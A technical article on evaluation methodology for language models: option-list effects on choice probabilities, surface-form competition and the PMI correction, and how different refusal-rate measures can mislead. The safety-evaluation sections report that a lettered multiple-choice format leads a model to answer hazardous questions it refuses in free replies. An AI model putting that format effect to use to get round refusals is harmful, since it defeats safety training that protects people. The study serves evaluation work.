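Evaluators can avoid competing wordings by labelling each option with a single letter. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a method that lists the options in the prompt, reads the logits of the answer letters and applies a softmax to only those logits. But the model then reads the options before it answers.

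### Options listed in the prompt

Adding an option to a prompt changes the network's input, so it can change every logit. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) still holds within any one softmax, but it doesn't determine how the logits for a list of three options relate to those for a list of two.

The most careful test so far of the effect of adding an option used Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of up to 255 options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that Jev's architecture and training data are not public, and that TypeSafe describes it as "neither small nor an LLM".

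Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev. Jev had to identify either what a customer wanted from a short message or the topic of a news story. For each text, they first offered only the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option and measured how much it changed the log-odds between the first two. Since Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, they ran each set of options twice to estimate this noise and subtract it.

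Every kind of added option changed the odds. Even an unrelated news topic did so, though it received at most 0.1% of the probability. In the customer-message tasks, it produced a typical (root-mean-square) shift of 0.20 to 0.23, somewhat above the noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Renormalisation can't explain such a shift, because it would leave the odds unchanged.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label produced the largest shifts. This paraphrase corresponds to the second recording of the symphony in Debreu's example. The table gives mean probabilities over 547 texts, along with the predictions of Luce's rule (dilution) and elimination by aspects (splitting).

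| | Right label | Wrong label, original wording | Wrong label, paraphrase | Both wrong wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – | 0.344 |
| After, as measured | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.360 |
| After, if Jev diluted | about 0.49 | about 0.26 | about 0.26 | about 0.51 |
| After, if Jev split evenly | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.344 |

The right label kept nearly all its probability, so Jev came close to splitting. The split was uneven, as the paraphrase got about a third of the two wrong wordings' combined probability. The right label's log-odds against the original wrong wording rose by 0.365, while dilution predicts no change and an even split predicts a rise of 0.69. Its log-odds against the two wrong wordings together fell by 0.110, while dilution predicts a fall of 0.69 and splitting predicts no change. Rajput and colleagues rejected both pure theories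 under their preregistered criteria.

The second column matters most for measurement. Anyone tracking only the original wording would have seen its probability fall by nearly a third, from 0.344 to 0.236, even though the total probability of the wrong answer across both wordings rose slightly.

The distortion also grew with the length of the list. When unrelated options padded the list, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. Rajput and colleagues estimate that a shift of 1 could turn a probability of 0.70 into anything from about 0.46 to 0.86. Accuracy fell much less, from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255.

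Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the experiment on Laya, an open model with a similar interface. Each doubling of the list widened the gap between the logits of the right option and a fixed rival by between 0.24 and 2.07. The version with the largest shift divides its logits by five before computing probabilities, so its shift in reported log-odds is nearer 0.4. IIA failed again, but longer lists favoured the right option in Laya, whereas unrelated padding eventually worked against it in Jev. An evaluator therefore can't correct for list length with a formula taken from another model.

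### Independent scores and joint scores

Rajput and colleagues ran two other systems on the same texts. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then normalises the scores, so it should follow Luce's rule, and it nearly did. Adding an option typically changed the odds between the original pair by only 0.01 to 0.03, and adding the paraphrase lowered the right label's odds against the two wrong wordings combined by 0.56.

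The other system was an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the options listed in its prompt and the probability of each option's name as its score. On average, the paraphrase left the odds between the original pair almost unchanged (−0.01) and lowered the right label's odds against both wrong wordings by 0.43, which is closer to dilution than to splitting. On individual texts, though, a single added option typically shifted the odds by 0.70 to 1.10, several times as much as in Jev. So the near-splitting in Jev is not good evidence that a language model would split when it reads a list of options.

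This also bears on whether evaluators should want IIA. *Prism-1* (2026) treats Luce's axiom as a requirement for consistent machine decisions and meets it by scoring each option independently of the others, so adding or removing unrelated options doesn't change a score. But such a system must dilute when the list contains two wordings of the same answer, as Kev-4B did. It gives sensible family totals only if someone has already removed or grouped the duplicates.

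Another way to get independent scores is to ask a separate yes/no question about each option. With Jev, this almost eliminated the effect of the list, leaving typical shifts below 0.02. But choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than giving Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the whole list. The separate probabilities also don't sum to one, as they should for a complete set of mutually exclusive options. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the average sum over such sets was 1.141 for Jev and 0.714 for probabilities read from a Qwen model's first token.

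The Jev experiment tested one version of one hosted classifier, which sorted short texts by topic or purpose. It included no refusals, harmful requests or other safety tasks. A language model drafted the paraphrases. The analysis of shifts used only texts on which both labels had a probability of at least 0.05, about a quarter of the total. The results are most relevant to safety tests in which a model chooses from a list of responses, and much less relevant to tests in which it writes freely.

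### Copies and removed options

Shares can be uneven even when the options are identical, so the uneven split in Jev does not by itself show that the paraphrases were poor. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three decision models, Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, lists of five copies of one correct option that differed only in position and in a random identifier. An even split would give each copy 0.2. The average gap between the highest and lowest shares was 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The d1 and GPT-6 models chose the first copy 76% to 98% of the time. In one list, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the first copy 0.82 and the fourth 0.02. The within-family share q can therefore depend heavily on an option's position, which is unrelated to its meaning.

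Munot also took lists with several correct choices, deleted the most probable correct one, and compared the next correct choice's new probability with what renormalising would predict. The averages differed by 0.01 to 0.13. If the correct choices had been substitutes, the second should have gained more than its proportional share, but it did so only for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on two of the three datasets. However, the choices were different tools, passages or legal articles, so there was little reason to expect them to behave like paraphrases.

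The thesis *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) tested language models on questions about values, which are closer to safety evaluation. It compared the probabilities that models gave to the listed answers in the World Values Survey with the answers of human respondents. Removing an answer that the model almost never chose repeatedly changed the balance among the others. For example, Johnson says a model asked how important family is might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important", but 75% and 15% after "not at all important" is removed.

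The odds between the two answers drop from 12:1 to 5:1, which IIA rules out. Elimination by aspects can't explain the result either, because under both theories removing an option can only raise the other probabilities or leave them unchanged, and here "very important" loses nine points. The network must be treating the shorter list as a different question. Johnson presents the figures as an illustration and doesn't report how often the effect occurred or its average size. The tests date from 2022 and used Google's LaMDA and PaLM, which have since been retired.

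More recent models have the same problem to very different degrees. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on choices between investment portfolios and added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one already on offer. Of the study's six consistency principles, the models violated IIA most. On an index where higher scores mean closer adherence, Gemma 4 scored 0.122 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.920.

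## What question-answering research found about competing wordings

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers who tested language models with multiple-choice questions worked out much of what we know about competing wordings. They often showed the model a question without its answer options, computed the probability of each option as a continuation, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. This method scored only one wording of each option, so an option could lose because the model assigned more probability to other wordings of the same answer.

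### The whirlpool bath

Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition in 2021. Their main example is a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model that isn't given the list will give much of its probability to "Bathtub". The model could be nearly certain that the answer is some kind of bath and still give "Puddle" a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath".

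The proposed correction divides the probability of each answer y by its probability without the question:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | "the answer is:")

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between question and answer, which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase with or without the question, so its rarity should roughly cancel out.

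Holtzman and colleagues tried the correction on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It gave the best accuracy on most of their 16 test sets, but the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, were mixed:

| Test set | Accuracy with raw probability (%) | Accuracy with the PMI correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday situations) | 61.0 | 66.7 |
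| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 63.3 |

They attribute the ARC-Easy result to the many correct answers that are stock phrases, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing. A stock phrase is fairly probable even without the question, so dividing by that probability penalises it.

To test whether competition caused the low raw scores, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA. One of these asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model reads each reason first, and the score is the probability of "the bar closed". Because the scored text is the same for both options, neither can gain an advantage from its wording. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability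 from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the score was about −12 with either wording.

This shows that wording can matter a great deal for one question, but the accuracy figures are less convincing. If competition were the main reason for the low raw scores, reversing the questions should have raised them, but accuracy rose for only four of the eight models, stayed the same for one, and fell for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). Reversing also makes some sentences less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

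### Why the correction is not a sum over synonyms

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) replied in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. An ideal method would choose the answer with the largest family probability. They pointed out that there is no general reason for the PMI correction to choose the same answer.

The within-family share shows why. For a wording w in family F, and a question x,

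P(w | x) / P(w) = [P(F | x) / P(F)] × [q(w | x) / q(w)]

where P(w), P(F) and q(w) are the values without the question. If the question doesn't change the share, the second factor is 1 and the wording drops out. But what remains is the change in the family probability, and we wanted the family probability itself.

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a toy example in which the question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the only words in the vocabulary are "dog", "puppy" and "cat". The first row of the table uses the paper's figures, and the other two rows change them.

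| | Without the question: dog, puppy, cat | With the question: dog, puppy, cat | Ratio for "dog" | Ratio for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Dogs are a common answer anyway | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| The question favours "puppy" | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

In every row, the model gives the two words for dogs a total probability of 0.6 given the question, so summing picks the dog. Raw probability always picks the cat. The correction picks the dog only in the first row. It fails in the second because dogs were already a popular answer, and in the third because the share of "dog" fell from a half to a sixth.

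Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the popularity problem as a new kind of competition. By Bayes' rule, the correction ranks answers by the probability of the question given the answer. An answer that fits many questions gets a lower score on each because its probability is divided among them.

The same problem would affect refusals. Dividing the probability of "I can't" after a harmful request by its probability after a neutral prompt measures how much the harmful request raises the chance of that phrase. A model that says "I can't" to 90% of all requests and one that says it to 1% of all requests would both have a ratio of 1.

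### A bound from the missing probability

Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave surface form competition a formal definition. For each listed answer, take the probability of its whole family and subtract the probability of the listed wording. Then add up the differences:

competition = Σ_i [P(F_i) − p(w_i)]

where w_i is the listed wording of answer i, F_i is its family, and every probability is conditional on the prompt. Nobody can compute this exactly without knowing all the synonyms. But it is easy to compute the total probability of the listed answers, M = Σ_i p(w_i), which they call the probability mass on answer choices. The unlisted synonyms can only have probability that the listed answers don't have, so

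0 ≤ competition ≤ 1 − M

As with the refusal lists discussed earlier, no listed answer may begin with another listed answer. This condition failed for at most 24 of the 1,140 questions used from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

The bound leads to a simple test. Competition cannot have changed the model's choice if the missing probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers:

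1 − M < p(top answer) − p(second answer)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. That leaves 0.1 for all other answers, which is less than the 0.2 gap between the two. Even if the whole 0.1 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied this test to six models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They compared prompts containing only the question with prompts that also listed the options by letter, so the model only had to produce "A" or "B". The table shows how often the test ruled out any effect of competition when the prompt also included two worked examples. The ranges cover the three test sets, and the last three models are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions.

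| Model | Question only | With lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.6–1.2% | 63–78% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.4–4.5% | 94–97% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 0.7–5.4% | 96–98% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 0.6–6.0% | 99–100% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.8–19.6% | 99.8–100% |

So when the instruction-tuned models were given lettered options, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of their choices. When they were given only the question, it could have affected at least 80%, although we can't tell from the test how many it did affect.

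When the prompt included the answer options, the PMI correction often made instruction-tuned models less accurate. With two examples, it cut text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 66.7% to 53.4% and FLAN-T5's from 55.2% to 39.2%. It still helped when the prompt contained only the question, raising text-davinci-003's accuracy from 49.6% to 54.2%, but this was well below the 66.7% the model reached with lettered options and no correction.

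A test can still be invalid when little probability is missing, because the bound rules out only errors from competing wordings. On CommonsenseQA, listing the options by letter raised OPT 30B's probability on the listed answers from 6% to 98%, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, where guessing would give 20%. The model had apparently learned from the prompt to answer with a letter but could not identify the correct one.

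### Evidence from newer models

The PMI correction is still used mainly to test base models on particular question sets. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared four ways of scoring answers on 15 base models. The correction gave the best accuracy for all 15 models on OpenBookQA and for none on ARC-Easy, which matches the results from 2021. *OLMES* therefore uses it for three of its ten test sets, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses it for the same three.

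The correction may also become less useful as models grow. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared how clearly different scoring methods separated a model's performance from chance. The correction won 66% of its comparisons on models with 2 billion parameters, but only 17% on models with 7 to 9 billion. They tested only three of the larger models, so they treat the difference as suggestive.

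Instruction tuning seems to reduce the missing probability in newer models too. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that chat models usually put more probability than their base versions on the relevant words, such as "Red" or "Blue" when the task is to pick a colour.

When the options are not in the prompt, competition still affects much larger models. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, used a language model to write up to five paraphrases of every answer, then scored each answer by its most probable wording. When they did this only for the correct answers, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, rose from 66.2% to 72.4%. This gain overstates the effect, because the correct answer gets up to six chances and each wrong answer gets one. When every answer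 had the same number of chances, accuracy was 66.5%.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. For an English model with 1 billion parameters, scoring by the best paraphrase lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy by only about two percentage points, but 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In one question about ecological relationships, the correct option, "parasite-host", had a log-probability of −4.2 (a probability of about 0.015) and lost to "mutualism" at −3.6 (about 0.027). Its paraphrase "parasitism" scored −0.5 (about 0.61).

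The test based on missing probability would have flagged this question. The four listed options had a combined probability of only 0.06, so 0.94 was missing, while the gap between the top two was 0.012. Most of the missing probability belonged to a single synonym of the correct answer.

Janeiro and colleagues also trained models from scratch on the same documents in English and in Spanish translation. With raw scoring, the English model was 5.3 points ahead on ARC-Easy, and the PMI correction only reduced this gap to 4.4. Competing wordings do not explain the whole gap, because using Spanish prompts for the Spanish model and adding worked examples reduced the raw gap to 1.8 points without any paraphrasing. Scoring each answer by its best paraphrase then removed the rest.

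Some evaluators avoid scoring listed answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), the model writes a free answer and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. This method accepts any wording the second model recognises as a match, and it changed the rankings of several models significantly. Scoring the answer letter that is most probable as the first token can also give a different result from reading the model's reply. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

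### Using the bound in safety evaluations

Listing the options almost eliminates missing probability in question answering, but it is a poor way to measure refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous subjects with and without lettered options. With the options, the model nearly always chose a letter, even for questions it refused in more than half of its free replies. The researchers traced the change mainly to the instruction to answer with a letter. To learn whether a model refuses, an evaluator therefore has to look at replies given without options, where more of the probability may be missing.

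The bound still works there. The evaluator lists wordings that count as refusals and wordings that count as compliance, making sure that no entry in either list is the beginning of another. Let r be the total probability of the listed refusals and c the total for listed compliance. The uncovered mass is

u = 1 − r − c

and should appear in the results next to r and c. If r is larger than c, the verdict that the model is more likely to refuse than comply is safe from splitting when

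r − c > u

Substituting for u gives r > 1/2. If the listed refusals hold more than half of the probability, the unlisted wordings cannot make compliance more likely than refusal. The same holds for compliance when c exceeds 1/2.

The bound protects the verdict but not the size of a reported probability. Since any part of the uncovered mass could be refusals, the true probability of refusal can be anywhere from r to r + u:

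| Listed refusals (r) | Listed compliance (c) | Uncovered mass (u) | Margin (r − c) | Verdict safe? | Possible refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.55–0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.55–0.95 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No | 0.45–0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.08 | No | 0.10–0.98 |

In the third row, listed refusals are nine times as probable as listed compliance, but the verdict is still uncertain because some probability falls on wordings in neither list. A score renormalised over the two lists would be 0.9 and would not reflect this uncertainty. Extending the lists reduces the uncovered probability, and summing over a whole family of wordings would remove the uncertainty if the lists were complete.

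The calculation also assumes that every listed wording leads to the behaviour it stands for. In the Llama data described earlier, about 13% of the replies that began with "I" were not refusals. If that rate applied to a prompt on which "I" had probability 0.55, the probability of a refusal beginning with "I" would be only about 0.48, and the verdict would no longer be safe.

A listed wording may be missing if the system reveals only its top 20 tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) estimates the probability of missing options by dividing up the probability left over from those 20 tokens. For the bound, an evaluator can count a missing wording as zero. This overestimates the uncovered mass, so a sound verdict may fail the test, but an unsound one will not pass.

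Comparisons between models need a stricter condition. An evaluator can be certain that one model refuses more often than another only if the first model's r is larger than the second's r + u. In the earlier example, one model refuses 80% of the time in eight equally likely wordings, and the other refuses 20% of the time in one. If the list has one refusal wording for each model and covers every compliant reply, the first model's refusal probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and the second's is exactly 0.2. Because 0.2 falls within the first model's range, the evaluator should not rank the two models.

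The bound is least helpful when a safety claim concerns a rare behaviour. It can show that a model complies less than 1% of the time only if the listed refusals hold more than 99% of the probability. If "I can't" were the only wording on the list and made up 88% of refusals, a model that refused every time would have r = 0.88, and the bound would show only that it complies at most 12% of the time.

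## Refusal rates

Evaluators use the term "refusal rate" for at least four different measurements, and these can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

The simplest measure is the greedy verdict. The evaluator generates one response to each prompt by taking the most probable token at every step, decides whether the response is a refusal, and reports the fraction of prompts refused. (People often call this the model's most likely response, but this method does not guarantee the most probable response overall.) The judged rate uses randomly sampled responses instead, usually several per prompt. A phrase-match rate uses a list of phrases instead of a judge, and any response that contains or begins with a listed phrase, such as "I cannot", counts as a refusal. An opening-token probability is the probability that the reply begins with a token such as "I" or a phrase such as "I can't", and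 it requires no generated responses. Some versions add up the probabilities of several openings or take the best-scoring one.

| Measure | What happens when the same refusals spread over more wordings |
|---|---|
| Greedy verdict | Nothing, until a compliant opening becomes more probable than every refusing one. Then the verdict flips to compliance. |
| Judged rate | Nothing, if the judge recognises every wording and the samples follow the model's own probabilities |
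| Phrase-match rate | Falls by the probability of the wordings that are not on the list |
| Opening-token probability | Falls to whatever the chosen opening still holds |

### A ranking reversal

Suppose two models receive the same harmful prompt. Model A refuses with probability 0.90, using nine wordings with probability 0.10 each, including "I can't". It complies with probability 0.10, using two openings with probability 0.05 each. Model B refuses with probability 0.60, using "I can't" with probability 0.55 and rarer wordings with a combined probability of 0.05, and complies with probability 0.40. An evaluator's phrase list contains "I can't" and three of A's other refusal wordings.

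| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which model seems to refuse more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy verdict | Refuses | Refuses | Neither |
| Judged rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Phrase-match rate | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| Probability of "I can't" | 0.10 | 0.55 | B |

Only the judged rate gives the right order. The log-probability of "I can't", which Habibi and colleagues use to trace refusals to training data, is 1.70 higher for B. Splitting this into log P(F) and log q shows that B's lower rate of refusal contributes −0.41 and its more uniform phrasing contributes +2.11. In general, a single-wording score reverses the order of two models whenever

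q_B / q_A > P(F_A) / P(F_B)

where A is the model that refuses more. Here the left side is 8.25 and the right side is 1.5, so the reversal is not a close call.

A longer list would make the phrase-match rate more accurate. With two more of A's wordings, A would score 0.60 and move ahead of B. But the evaluator has to know which wordings to add, and can't tell from B's score that any are missing.

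The greedy verdict hides the difference between the models but does not reverse it. It can also be wrong about a single model. If each of A's nine refusals had probability 0.098 and one compliant reply had the remaining 0.118, A would refuse 88% of the time, but greedy decoding would select the compliant reply.

Refusal rates measured with greedy decoding miss some compliance, because a model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding may comply when its responses are sampled. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks and labelled each response by a majority vote of three classifiers. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the share of these prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal ranged from 3% for Llama-3.1-8B to 17%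 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Why refusals suit a single-token score

A score based on a single wording is accurate when that wording has nearly all the probability of its family of paraphrases. Refusals come closer to meeting this condition than most behaviours because they tend to begin in the same few ways.

The *SDialog* averages given earlier, 0.95 for "I" on harmful requests and 0.26 for "Here" on harmless ones, show the difference. An average of 0.95 means the model can have given "I" a probability below 0.5 on at most a tenth of the harmful requests. The 0.26 is harder to interpret, because the model might spread its probability over many openings on every request, or it might be certain of "Here" on a quarter of the requests and certain of something else on the rest. In either case, no single token could represent compliance the way "I" represents refusal.

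Epifantsev and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all its refusals began with "I", while its other responses most often began with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%). Howard and colleagues found a longer shared opening in Qwen2.5-7B. The model refused 91 of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

How well an opening token identifies refusals also depends on how often the model refuses. For Qwen3-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues used two opening tokens, "I" and "As" (from "As a language model"). These began 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other responses, compared with 1.7% of other responses for Llama. But Qwen refused only 375 times in 29,344 responses, so about 350 refusals and 230 other responses began with one of the two tokens. Roughly 40% of the responses that began like refusals were therefore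 not refusals, compared with 13% for Llama, which refused about 10% of the time. An evaluator who treated the frequency of these openings as a refusal rate would get 2.0% for Qwen, while the labelled rate was 1.3%.

As with Llama, these labels came from phrase matching, so the check could not have found a large class of refusals in unfamiliar words.

### Refusals that begin differently

"I" also begins offers of help, which can turn into refusals. Howard and colleagues give the example "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews". They built a list of refusal openings for each model, partly by searching its refusals for phrases that almost never began anything else. They could not include "I can help", because it also begins ordinary helpful answers. Only 31 of the 8,512 greedy refusals across the seven models began with an offer of help.

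The lists missed other refusals much more often. In all, they missed 715 greedy refusals, or 8.4%. Over a third of these began by deflecting, for example by expressing sympathy or describing the assistant's purpose. About a quarter objected to the request or its premise without declining outright, and another quarter declined explicitly in words not on the lists.

The phrase lists missed 2.5% of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3% of those by Qwen2.5-7B, even though each model had its own list. At these error rates, if two models both refused every prompt, their refusal rates as measured by phrase matching would differ by about 18 percentage points.

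Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of 91 refusals with the same words. Those 91 refusals were responses to plainly harmful requests, while the larger set also included milder requests and harmless ones that the model refused by mistake. One opening can therefore cover nearly all refusals of blatantly harmful requests but miss many refusals of other requests, so q for a single-wording score changes with the prompts.

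Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, came close to changing the wording of refusals while holding their frequency fixed. They collected eleven sets of prompts that models either should refuse or refuse wrongly, for reasons ranging from hate speech to missing information. For each set, they computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on those prompts and on harmless ones. Adding this difference to the activations during generation, a technique called steering, makes the model refuse more.

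All eleven versions raised the rate at which Gemma-2-9B refused prompts it should decline, to between 92% and 100% according to a classifier, but the refusals differed in content. Steering with prompts that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while steering with incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Some of the safety prompts produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers. A score based on the phrase "I can't" would probably have varied a great deal across the versions, even though the classifier's rates were nearly the same.

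Joad and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, so this last step is an inference. The steering was also strong enough to make Gemma refuse at least 93% of harmless prompts, and several of the eleven sets have little to do with safety. The experiment shows that a model can refuse in very different styles at the same rate. The refusals that Howard and colleagues collected without steering are better evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

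### Temperature

Temperature affects the measures differently because it changes the balance between concentrated and spread-out behaviours. Suppose a model refuses in one wording with probability 0.4 and complies in six wordings with 0.1 each. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so the refusal rate becomes

0.4^(1/T) / [0.4^(1/T) + 6 × 0.1^(1/T)]

The last column of the table swaps the two behaviours, so that six wordings refuse and one complies.

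| Temperature | Refusal rate, one refusing wording | Refusal rate, six refusing wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |

As the temperature rises further, the seven wordings become equally likely and the first rate approaches 1/7, a value that depends only on how many wordings each behaviour has. If real refusals are more concentrated in a few wordings than compliance is, raising the temperature should usually make a model refuse less.

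The results from Howard and colleagues mostly agree. They measured how often seven models refused prompts that they should refuse, on three benchmarks, under greedy decoding and under sampling at temperature 2. The refusal rate was lower with sampling in 18 of the 21 cases, higher in two and unchanged in one. The largest drop was from 88.3% to 78.7%, for Qwen3.8-27B on the WildJailbreak benchmark. Part of that drop comes from incoherent text, which counted as a failure to refuse and made up as much as 7% of the responses in that setting.

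These drops are much smaller than the one in the example, partly because the researchers also truncated the distribution, keeping only the more likely tokens at each step. Without strong truncation, high temperatures can ruin the text. When the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default settings at temperature 2, their detector flagged 99.97% of its responses as incoherent. Truncation therefore makes the experiment a realistic test of high-temperature sampling, but it also prevents the experiment from isolating the effect of the formula above.

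It does show clearly how temperature changes the wording of refusals. Howard and colleagues took 1,019 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sorted ten sampled responses to each by form:

| Response | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a listed opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Any other refusal | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
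| All refusals | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.5% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclassified | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between temperatures 1 and 2, the phrase-match rate fell by 25 points and the judged rate by 3. On the log scale, the phrase-match rate fell by 0.43. Changes in phrasing accounted for 0.39 of this and changes in how often the model refused for only 0.03 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Someone relying on the phrase list would have concluded that high temperature had badly damaged the model's safety training.

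The judged rate may itself be too high. Three of the researchers labelled 50 responses by hand, and the classifiers agreed with their majority on 45. In the other five cases, the classifiers labelled the response a refusal and most of the researchers did not. Such errors matter most for refusals that matched none of the researchers' phrase rules, such as "I would advise against such prejudiced or harmful stereotypes", because only the classifiers identified them. These refusals rose from 6.5% of responses to 18.5%. Even if none of them were real, the refusal rate would have fallen by 15 points, well short of the 25 that the list suggests.

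### When the answer format removes refusals

The probability of "I" can fall because a model refuses less often, not only because its refusals have moved to other wordings. In the multiple-choice tests by Epifantsev and colleagues, described earlier, refusals almost disappeared.

Their clearest evidence comes from 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in more than half of its free replies but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They built up the multiple-choice prompt in steps. When the prompt listed the options and said that one was correct, "I" still had a probability of 0.34 to 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered that to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The wording and position of the instruction made little difference.

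If the correct letter has a probability of 0.75, all refusals together have at most 0.25, however the model words them. Splitting probability among differently worded refusals therefore can't explain why the model is more likely to answer than to refuse.

The network's internal activations also changed. Epifantsev and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on refused and accepted prompts and measured how closely the activations on each question pointed in that direction, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In Llama, free-response versions of the refused questions scored 0.11 to 0.12, while the multiple-choice versions scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

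All four measures of refusal would correctly show that the model rarely refuses these multiple-choice questions. Finding out how it treats the same questions in free replies would require a different prompt, and neither a longer list of refusal wordings nor more samples would help.

The letter a model scores highest as its first token can also differ from the answer it writes, as the 2024 study *My Answer is C* found with Llama-2-7B-Chat. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it is an early example of why evaluators need to check first-token scores against written responses.

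### Margins between word lists

Some researchers compare a list of refusal words with a list of compliance words, which seems to avoid dependence on any one phrase. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use 26 refusal entries, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "policy", and 21 compliance entries, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". They break each entry into tokens, take the ten highest logits from each list and compute

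S = (mean of the ten compliance logits) − (mean of the ten refusal logits)

A positive S is supposed to indicate that the model leans towards compliance.

Averaging logits is not the same as adding probabilities. Suppose ten refusal tokens have a combined probability of 0.5. If each has 0.05, their mean log-probability is −3.0. If one has 0.491 and the other nine have 0.001 each, the combined probability is still 0.5, but the mean is −6.3. With the compliance words unchanged, S rises by 3.3, as if the model had become much more willing to comply. (Logits and log-probabilities differ by the same constant for every token, so the constant cancels in S.)

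This error is in the opposite direction from that of a single-wording score. When a model concentrates its refusals on "I can't", the probability of "I can't" rises but the mean over the list falls. Actual refusals are concentrated, so S probably understates them.

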